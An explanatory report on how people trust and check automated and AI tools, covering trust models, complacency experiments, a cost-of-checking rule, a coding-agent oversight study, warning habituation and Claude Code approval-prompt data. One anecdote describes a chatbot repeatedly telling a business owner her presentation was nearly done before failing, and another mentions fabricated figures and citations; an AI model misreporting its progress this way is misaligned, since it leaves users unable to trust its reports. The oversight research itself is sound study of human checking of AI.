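Suppose a user starts undecided, with α = β = 1, and gives a failure five times the weight of a success, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5.

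| What the user has seen | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 21 / 22 | 0.95 |
| 20 successes, 1 failure | 21 / 27 | 0.78 |
| The same, then 20 more successes | 41 / 47 | 0.87 |
| 200 successes | 201 / 202 | 0.995 |
| 200 successes, 1 failure | 201 / 207 | 0.97 |

The same failure lowers the newcomer's trust by 17 points out of 100 and the experienced user's by between 2 and 3. With a tool of constant reliability r, trust eventually approaches rw₁ / (rw₁ + (1 − r)w₂), where w₁ is the weight given to successes and w₂ the weight given to failures. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, these weights give about 0.79. If a user weighs failures more heavily than successes, their trust will therefore settle below the tool's actual reliability. This agrees with *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which describes how people often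 underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected a machine to be flawless.

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They received advice from an imperfect detector and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model. These are good results, but they relied on regular trust ratings. The model received each person's first ten ratings and then a fresh rating every ten trials. The error rose to 0.085 when fresh ratings came only every 25 trials, so a company that never asks its users about trust should expect larger errors.

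The model also didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang gave the name "oscillators" to people whose trust swung up and down throughout, and "disbelievers" to the four people who reported almost no trust from beginning to end. Averaging trust across a department could hide both groups.

### What the Beta model leaves out

Guo and Yang list several simplifications in their model, which treats each result as a success or failure and assumes that the user learns the result at once and that the tool's ability never changes. The data covered about an hour and so can't confirm what the model implies about months of use.

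The assumption that the user learns the result matters most when a human checks the outputs. A user can count only the failures she notices, and she will probably count the others as successes. Say a tool gets 20 of 200 outputs wrong. With the weights above, a user who notices all 20 ends with trust of 0.64, but one who notices only 5 ends with 0.88. Poor checking can thus produce high trust. If high trust then leads to less checking, as the idea of complacency suggests, the user will notice even fewer failures.

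The assumption of constant ability causes problems when a vendor updates the tool. For example, an update might make one output in five wrong after a user has seen 200 flawless ones. Over the next 50 outputs she sees 10 failures, and her trust falls to 0.83. A colleague who starts on the day of the update and sees the same 50 outputs ends with trust of 0.45. The experienced user's trust stays higher because the formula never discounts old evidence, even though her first 200 outputs are now misleading.

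The formula also omits usefulness, the seriousness of an error and the order of events. It uses only totals, so a failure on the first day affects today's trust as much as a failure yesterday.

### When the tool gets better or worse

Heather Neyedli and her colleagues at Dalhousie University tested whether people's trust in a tool follows changes in its reliability (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, 2024). People judged which of two colours dominated an image, with recommendations from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust fell in both groups.

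Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the design with a direct measure of behaviour. They told 80 people recruited online to imagine they were surveying soil, shown as blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. Each person answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The behavioural measure was dependence, the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer. The aid's accuracy changed by ten percentage points after every 50 trials, and participants rated their trust after every ten.

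Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Dependence tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the two groups' trends was. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change without a change in trust.

The change in dependence may have a simpler cause. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they probably felt least sure in those cases. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers that people hold with more confidence. People could therefore change their answers more often with the better aid, even without noticing that it was more accurate.

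Participants in that experiment never learned whether their answers were correct, which would make it hard to adjust their trust. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, showed 80 people the true answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow reliability. People whose aid started out accurate trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even though by the end their aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

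The aid gave both groups 225 correct recommendations out of 300, so the Beta model would predict the same final trust for two people with the same starting attitude and weights. The first 50 trials evidently mattered more than the model allows. Holland and Neyedli suspect complacency, because people's scores fell as the aid got worse. But they did not measure how much people depended on the aid in this experiment, and scores would also fall if people followed it at a constant rate.

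Other experiments do find that trust reflects reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who worked with a more reliable aid rated their trust in it at 3.14 on average, compared with 2.30 for those who had a less reliable one. That study compared separate groups, whereas the Dalhousie participants had to notice a gradual change in a single aid. People can also judge reliability before they have seen enough to know it, as participants did with a robot in the virtual-reality experiment in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024).

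These experiments are evidence against assuming that users will become suspicious on their own if a tool deteriorates, although sorting coloured squares for a few dollars is very different from reviewing contracts or code. Participants in the 2025 study had perfect feedback and 300 examples within a single session, whereas a reviewer at work gets feedback late or not at all. Whoever maintains the tool should therefore tell her when its error rate has changed.

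### Rail signallers and the value of understanding

Balfe and colleagues studied British rail signallers who had all used the same automated system for at least five years, whereas laboratory volunteers first use the automation on the day of the experiment. The system, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect it to make a poor choice. They have to anticipate its choices because it doesn't indicate which route it will set next.

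A researcher sat with 21 signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average they spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The share of time spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, and signallers at the same desk, with nearly the same trains, behaved quite differently. One man, observed twice at a smoothly running desk, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

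The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who seldom intervened agreed more strongly than those who intervened more often that they understood how the system works and why it makes its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for overall trust, for the system's feedback and for one of the statements on reliability. The two groups rated its competence similarly. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, understanding a system may matter more to trust than its reliability or competence, which are the main factors in laboratory results.

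This conclusion rests on only 13 signallers after exclusions, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, or 57 combinations, of which about three would look significant by chance. They found nine significant results, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but any single one could be a fluke. The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may intervene less because they know when it will cope, or those who leave it alone may simply feel that they understand it.

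No statement in the questionnaire distinguished the signallers who monitored a lot from those who monitored little. In the detection model D = L × R × A, monitoring corresponds most closely to L, the chance that a person looks, so the questionnaire did not help predict looking, the first step of the check.

The signallers' trust nonetheless depended on operating conditions. They agreed that ARS performs well when trains run normally and strongly disagreed that it does when services are disrupted. They had apparently learned its limits through years of use. Knowing those limits helps people check a system more than a high or low opinion of it overall. Signallers could learn them because a badly routed train is visible on the screen. Users learn much less from experience with an AI tool whose errors look like its correct output.

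### Why people keep using tools that fail them

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that serious errors did not necessarily drive users away, contrary to what most accounts of trust imply. In 2025, the researchers, several of them at Google, collected video diaries from 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore and interviewed them in their homes and offices. Many participants felt that AI had made them more able to act on their own goals, which the study calls a gain in agency, and that feeling often outweighed errors when they explained why they kept using it.

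One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her change her life in larger ways. A medical student who got an invented figure in answer to an investment question said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

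Beacock and colleagues argue that these accounts undermine two earlier assumptions: that people need a system to be reliable before they will adopt it, and that trust builds in steps and collapses with failure, as in Muir's model. They propose that people judge chatbots mainly by what the chatbots do for them.

The study can't show statistically that perceived gains predict continued use better than errors do, because it measured neither in a way that allows the comparison. By its own account, its data do not permit firm causal conclusions. The sample also consisted of daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error.

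The findings are also weaker evidence against Lee and See's account than against Muir's. If trust is only one influence on reliance, people can sensibly use a tool they don't trust. Suppose a good draft saves a user 30 minutes and a bad one wastes 60. If 70% of drafts are good, she gains 21 minutes and loses 18 per draft on average, so the tool saves her time even though nearly a third of its drafts are bad. One participant reasoned similarly, accepting a small chance of error when he thought the consequences would be minor.

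A risk assessment should distinguish continued use from unchecked use, since the medical student might verify every figure from now on, or none. But the study gives reason to doubt one possible safeguard, that people will abandon a tool that makes too many mistakes. It also suggests that some users are poorly placed to catch errors. Participants who doubted their own abilities often deferred more to the chatbot, and a German lawyer said its wrong answers were so believable that she found them hard to tell from right ones.

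### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool that displays its confidence in each output could, in principle, show users which outputs to trust, something they find hard to learn for themselves. The displayed confidence has to be accurate, so that about 90% of the outputs marked "90% sure" are correct. In a hypothetical case, a tool reads 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. It marks 200 as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 it got wrong. A clerk who checks only those 200 can catch up to 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work, but she will miss the other 10. If the tool is often wrong when it shows high confidence, the display directs her attention away from the errors she most needs to see.

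Experiments on transparency, meaning how much a tool reveals about the basis of its advice, offer indirect evidence about such displays. In *Transparent Automated Advice*, the study with the more and less reliable aids, greater transparency cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and reduced the workload people reported, but had no effect on their trust. People evidently used the extra information without changing their opinion of the aid, so a trust survey would not have shown the benefit.

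Explanations can also maintain trust. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which people who learned why automation might err kept trusting and using it. Whether that is desirable depends on the tool. An explanation that tells users when to expect errors should help them check, but one that only makes errors seem excusable may leave them checking too little.

### Recovering trust after an error

In the Beta model, trust recovers slowly after a failure. The user who had seen 20 successes before the first failure needs another 105 successes in a row to return to her earlier trust level of 0.95. After 200 successes, a failure lowers trust much less, but full recovery takes 1,005 more successes.

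The timing and severity of an error also affect recovery. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people reviewed 14 images with an AI classifier, in the role of either a military operator or a social media moderator. For most participants, the classifier flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and this false alarm came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error in the same position.

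Several participants who saw an error at the start said that the correct answers that followed led them to trust the system. People in the military role were less forgiving of a severe early error, and some said that a system capable of such a mistake would always need a human check. All the significant differences between individual conditions were in the military setting.

The effect of timing alone was small. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, and the paper reports no significant difference between a severe error at the start and one at the end in the military setting. This seems to conflict with Holland and Neyedli's finding that early experience had the lasting effect. The designs may explain the conflict, since a single glaring error in 14 images is easier to remember than a slow drift over 300 trials. Until someone tests both in one experiment,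 a risk assessment shouldn't assume that the first or the latest impression will dominate.

Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the order of outputs, for example by ending a session on easy cases that the tool gets right. Users would then leave with more trust in the tool, even though it had become no more accurate. They also cite a study in which explanations did little to restore trust in a social robot when its error had serious consequences.

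Research on trust repair often treats recovery as the goal. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could detect when its owner's trust drops and try to win it back. If the robot has just given someone the wrong medicine, the loss of trust is probably justified, and the owner, now more cautious, may catch the next mistake. Before trying to restore users' trust, a company should therefore compare the tool's error rate with how often people check its work.

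## Why reliable tools get checked less

People tend to check a tool less as it makes fewer errors. A reviewer who checks less may be using her time well, or she may have stopped noticing what the tool does. Researchers have tried to tell these two cases apart since the early 1990s, when a flight simulation experiment produced the first evidence of how complacency affects performance.

### The flight simulation experiment

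Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 volunteers work on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch themselves. For some volunteers, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

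After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant condition had a consistently poor routine, so steadiness may matter as well as quality. A routine that varies in reliability regularly goes through periods when it misses a lot, which gives the person using it a reason to keep looking.

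When monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Fatigue from watching should have lowered detection in that condition too, so it probably doesn't explain why the busier volunteers missed so many failures. A vendor who tests a human check by asking reviewers only to look for errors is reproducing the easy condition, whereas at work the same reviewers also have messages to answer and deadlines to meet.

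Later studies suggest that unreliable tools can also make people less likely to catch failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the job by hand.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people allocate attention. Busy people attend first to the tasks that suffer soonest from neglect. An aircraft drifts off course within seconds if the pilot stops steering, but usually nothing happens for a long time if she stops watching a system that the automation is also watching. Her attention therefore moves to the manual work.

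Automation bias can develop in a similar way. A tool's advice gives the person a quick answer, so she gives too little attention to evidence that contradicts it. She may then make an omission error, failing to act because the tool raised no alarm, or a commission error, acting on wrong advice. In the detection model D = L × R × A, complacency mainly lowers the chance of looking (L), and automation bias mainly lowers the chance of recognising the error (R). On the attention account, too little attention can cause both problems.

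Eye-tracking studies support part of this account. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Yet complacency did not disappear when researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, so people can evidently look at information without attending to it.

How well people cope with a tool's failure also depends on how it fails. In one simulated process-control task, people worked with an aid that was always right until it unexpectedly failed. The group that lost the aid altogether took longer and was somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much more in the group that received a wrong diagnosis from it. A fluent but wrong answer from an AI tool is more like the wrong diagnosis, so a company that tests its staff only by switching the tool off will probably underestimate how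 much such answers reduce accuracy.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in both individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A risk assessment therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers are very likely to catch errors just because they are senior or have been told to be careful.

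### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures alone do not prove complacency. A researcher can say that someone checks too little only after establishing how much checking would have been right. A warehouse manager who opens one crate in ten will miss about nine in ten of the damaged ones, but whether that is careless depends on what the crates contain and how long each takes to open.

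Merritt and colleagues raise a related problem, that some researchers infer complacency only when a person has missed an error. This is circular, because it treats the missed error as both the evidence for complacency and its effect. It also means that a person who never checks a tool would not count as complacent if the tool happened never to fail.

Researchers have worked out standards for how often people should check simple displays. For a bank of dials, theory suggests looking at each one often enough to catch its fastest movements. In one experiment with six dials, people came closer to this standard when the fast-moving dials were in the middle of the bank than at its edges, even though the layout did not change how often they needed to look.

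*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention in a way that had a higher penalty, which seems to suggest they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That won't hold for every task, because when each check takes noticeable time or effort, the right amount of checking depends on how often the tool errs.

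### What a look is worth

For someone deciding whether to check one more output, the standard can be a simple comparison. Let e be the tool's error rate, q the chance that a look finds the error and stops it, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of looking. (In this rule L stands for the loss, not for the chance of looking as in D = L × R × A, and q does the work of R × A.) Checking pays when

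e × q × L > c

Suppose a check costs $1 of a clerk's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught prevents a $1,000 loss.

| Tool's error rate | Expected saving from one look | Cost of one look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $8.00 | $1 |
| 1 in 400 | $2.00 | $1 |
| 1 in 800 | $1.00 | $1 |
| 1 in 4,000 | $0.20 | $1 |

When a tool makes fewer than one error in 800 outputs, checking them costs more than it saves. A clerk who read every output when the tool made one error in 100, and reads none now that it makes one in 4,000, may have been right both times. By this standard, checking should fall in a well-run office when its tool improves enough.

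The rule depends on the numbers the clerk puts into it, and experience can mislead her about all of them. Her estimate of the error rate, for instance, leaves out the errors she misses.

Rare, large losses are even harder to learn about. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $200 each and the remaining one costs $1 million, so the average loss is about $1,200. A clerk who has seen 50 errors has about a 95% chance of never having seen the $1 million kind, so she will probably think that errors cost $200. If they did, a $1 check would be worth making only when the tool errs more than once in 160 outputs. At the true average loss, it is worth making even when the tool errs only about once in 960. If the tool errs once in 500 outputs, a clerk who believes errors cost $200 will stop checking, although each $1 check would save $1.92 on average. An average in dollars is a poor guide if a loss could bankrupt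 the firm or kill someone.

Errors also tend to cluster, so some outputs can be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking all of them. Suppose a tool reads 16,000 invoices and gets 10 wrong, or one in 1,600. Under the rule, that rate seems too low to justify checking every invoice. But if 8 of the 10 errors are among 400 invoices in foreign currencies, the error rate there is one in 50, and each check is worth $16. Checking only those 400 would cost $400 and save $6,400 on average. A check on any of the other 15,600 is worth about 10 cents, so the right policy is to leave them alone.

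When a tool's errors cluster in time, a few checks can be worth making even if the errors they catch don't justify the effort, because a check also shows whether the neighbouring outputs need checking. For example, a tool might suddenly get one output in ten wrong after a faulty update. If the clerk checks one output in 50 at random and recognises 80% of the errors she looks at, she will find her first error after about 625 outputs on average, when the tool has already made more than 60. If she checks none, she will learn about the problem only when a customer complains.

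The person who checks often doesn't bear the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong output costs a customer $1,000 but causes the clerk only the equivalent of $50 in trouble with her boss. Checking is then not worth her time once errors are rarer than one in 40, although it remains worthwhile down to one in 800 if the customer's loss is counted. Too much checking can also result, when a manager who doesn't pay for the clerk's time demands that she check everything. A risk assessor who finds too little checking should look at who bears the losses from errors and who pays for the time spent checking before attributing the problem to inattention.

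### When the tool takes over more of the work

So far q has been fixed, but it can fall once people stop following the work. Automation can do more or less of a task. It may gather information, analyse it, choose an action, or carry it out. For example, a bank's tool might list unusual payments, judge which are probably fraudulent, recommend freezing an account, or freeze it.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared tasks with different degrees of automation. It converted each study's significant differences into ranks and correlated performance with the degree of automation. When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (average correlation 0.51). When it broke down and people had to take over, more automation was associated with worse performance (average correlation −0.34 across nine studies). People with more automation also tended to know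 less about what was going on, though this result was less consistent.

The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that included this step, the correlation was 0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 studies also used students as participants.

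Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 studies, think simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from such experiments. The experiments also tested whether people could take over after a complete breakdown, which is easier to notice than one wrong figure in a finished report. The experiments still give a risk assessor a reason to measure q again when a tool that used to make suggestions starts to act on them.

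### Checking by stakes, and lapses nobody notices

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews, followed by an experiment, on how people oversee AI agents. The 12 interviewees, all regular users of generative AI, described something close to the cost-of-checking rule. They checked more when a task was important and less when they were in a hurry or had seen the tool succeed. One would not use an AI's output directly in high-priority work but readily accepted it when little was at stake. Another described how they stopped checking: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

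One user knowingly skipped checks and called it a problem of discipline. Others noticed only afterwards that they had skipped them. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening, and another resumed checking after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviews can't show how common unnoticed lapses are, because people can report only the ones they eventually noticed.

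The experiment tested oversight more directly. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke one requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

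Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had rarely skipped checking altogether:

| What participants did in the 71 tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
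| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes. In 23 tasks, people checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. An activity log would show that people looked in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), but they fixed the defect in only 43% of those 65. Poor checking is also less worth doing. If q is 0.43 rather than 0.8, a $1 look that could prevent a $1,000 loss stops paying at about one error in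 430 instead of one in 800.

Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

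A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

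The experiment probably understates how hard people try, since nothing real depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. It may also overstate how often they catch errors. Two thirds of the tasks contained an error, far more than most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The results also depended heavily on the defect, with participants fixing 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another.

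### Telling a sensible reduction from a careless one

To find out whether people are right to check less, an employer can start by measuring the quantities in the rule. Someone other than the usual reviewers can audit a random sample of the unchecked outputs to estimate e and get some idea of L. The employer can estimate q by planting errors and measuring what share of them people catch when they check, and c by timing the checks. If e × q × L is well below c for the outputs that people skip, they are right to skip them.

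Which outputs people still check can also suggest why they are checking less. An accountant who opens half as many invoices as last year, but still opens every one in a foreign currency, where most of the errors are, has probably learned something about the tool. A colleague who has made the same overall reduction by cutting back equally on everything has probably just got used to it. Similarly, skipping trivial outputs to save time on a busy day is reasonable, but skipping the important ones as well is not.

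A person who has cut back on checking for good reasons should check more when those reasons no longer hold. If her employer announces that an update has made the tool less reliable, she should check more before any harm occurs, and continue until she has seen enough correct outputs to justify relaxing. One correct output is weak evidence that a tool that has just failed is reliable again, so the sharp drop in the programming experiment, if real, would be hard to justify.

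Asking people about individual outputs can expose lapses they haven't noticed. The employer would ask the reviewer what she checked and how sure she is right after each decision, before anyone knows the result. A reviewer who deliberately skipped a check can say so and should be less sure, while one who believes she checked carefully but never tested the relevant requirement has lapsed without knowing it. Ratings of thoroughness are more useful than ratings of confidence for finding these unnoticed lapses, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. In the programming experiment, people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness, on average, almost one point out of five higher on the one they fixed.

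General attitudes are weaker evidence. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people an online questionnaire that included statements about monitoring automation. The answers correlated moderately with how often people said they would check the automation in imaginary situations. Such a questionnaire might help an employer choose whom to observe first, but it does not measure what people do at work.

### Practising with failures

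People who have seen a tool fail behave differently from people who have only been told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw the system miss faults during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors.

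But the same people were no less complacent about the system's other function, diagnosis, and no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In a related experiment, people whose training included rare failures of a decision aid checked its recommendations more than people who had not experienced those failures, though still not enough. Training seems to teach people to look for the kind of failure they have practised with. If an insurer trains staff on claims its AI tool failed to flag, they may not get better at noticing claims the tool flagged for the wrong reason.

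These results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple practice does not overcome complacency, because simple practice with a reliable tool mostly consists of watching it succeed, whereas this kind of training deliberately includes failures. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared people who had worked with a fault-diagnosis aid for different lengths of time before it failed. They also compared first failures with second ones, and found that failures had a stronger effect than length of use. In the programming experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that rise may reflect practice with the tasks, and neither result shows how long the benefit lasts.

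### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. A doctor might write down her diagnosis before the software displays its own. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, which is what psychologists call a design that makes people think about a problem before or while they receive help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI advice. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people will probably look for ways around them at work.

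A person who decides before seeing the tool's answer has something to compare it with, and she can look more closely where the two differ. Deciding first also creates a record of how often people change their answers to match the tool's and whether they were right to, which the employer can check. But a person can defeat the purpose by answering carelessly at first, just as she can approve an output without reading it.

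Few people will write 400 lines of code before reading an agent's version, but they can still decide in advance what a correct result would look like. In the refund task, the one test that exposed the defect checked that a charge and an equal refund left a balance of zero. A programmer who had written down that requirement beforehand would have had that test.

Deciding first takes longer, so it is worth doing only for some outputs. Suppose a quick look costs $1 and catches 40% of errors, deciding first costs $5 and catches 80%, and each missed error costs $1,000. The extra $4 catches another 40% of errors, so it is worth spending only if the tool errs more than once in 100 outputs. If the error rate is between one in 400 and one in 100, a quick look is the better choice. If each missed error costs $100,000, deciding first is worth the extra $4 down to an error rate of one in 10,000.

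## How people handle repeated approval requests from AI agents

A coding agent that asks before each action may show its user dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, too many for the user to plan a careful test for each one. The right answer is nearly always yes. These prompts are new, but people have clicked through security warnings and medical alerts for decades, and researchers have measured how their responses change with repetition.

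### What repetition does to a warning

Habituation appears in brain activity within minutes. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020), 22 young adults viewed screenshots of 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary program windows while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood flow in their brains. Each image appeared six times, in random order, for three seconds at a time. Activity changed in 15 brain regions as the images repeated. It fell steadily over the six showings in 13 of them and rose in the other two, which belong to a network that tends to become active when people's minds wander.

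Some brain regions reacted more strongly to the warnings than to the ordinary windows, including one that earlier studies had linked to anticipating something bad. But the reaction there faded about as quickly for both. Making a message alarming doesn't seem to keep people from getting used to it, at least in a scanner, where nothing bad can follow.

People's attention to a warning may drop most the first time it is repeated. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell dramatically the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

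*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined a five-day brain-scanning and eye-tracking experiment with a three-week field experiment, to study people's decisions as well as their brain responses. People's attention to warnings declined over the five days, despite partly recovering overnight. In the field experiment, people installing apps on their mobile devices saw warnings about the permissions each app requested, and they heeded these warnings less and less over the three weeks.

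Some participants got warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with an added symbol, a red background or a jiggling motion. They kept heeding the warnings at a high rate. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), an announcement from the researchers' university, the changes helped people notice and follow warnings 20 percent more of the time. The scanning results also make short laboratory studies more credible, because *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the pattern seen in single sessions persisted over a working week.

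A 2013 experiment described by Vance and colleagues comes closer to supervising an agent. People saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. An approval prompt for a dangerous command is similar to the changed box, because it has the same frame and buttons as the harmless prompts before it.

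Habituation to one kind of message can also spread to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and an fMRI study on how routine notifications weaken people's response to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A user who dismisses trivial prompts all day may therefore respond less to important ones.

### Repeated alerts in a clinic

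Clinicians override most of the alerts they get from medical software, such as reminders of overdue vaccinations and warnings about drugs that interact badly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One was overload, meaning that clinicians receive too many messages at once to pick out the useful ones. The other was desensitization, meaning that a particular alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it.

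One study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. If a clinician who gets three reminders a visit accepts 20% of them, a similar colleague who gets four would be expected to accept about 14%, and one who gets five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

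These results support the overload explanation. To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found only one whose acceptance peaked early and then dropped. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the drop.

Six reminders are not many, however, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year. They may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinical evidence for desensitization over months is therefore mixed. An override also isn't necessarily a mistake, since clinicians often know something about the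 patient that the software doesn't.

### What Claude Code's users do

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, although users could turn the prompts off. Its usage records show how people respond to these prompts in their own work.

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

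Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave less weight to the rise in interruptions and summarised the finding as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

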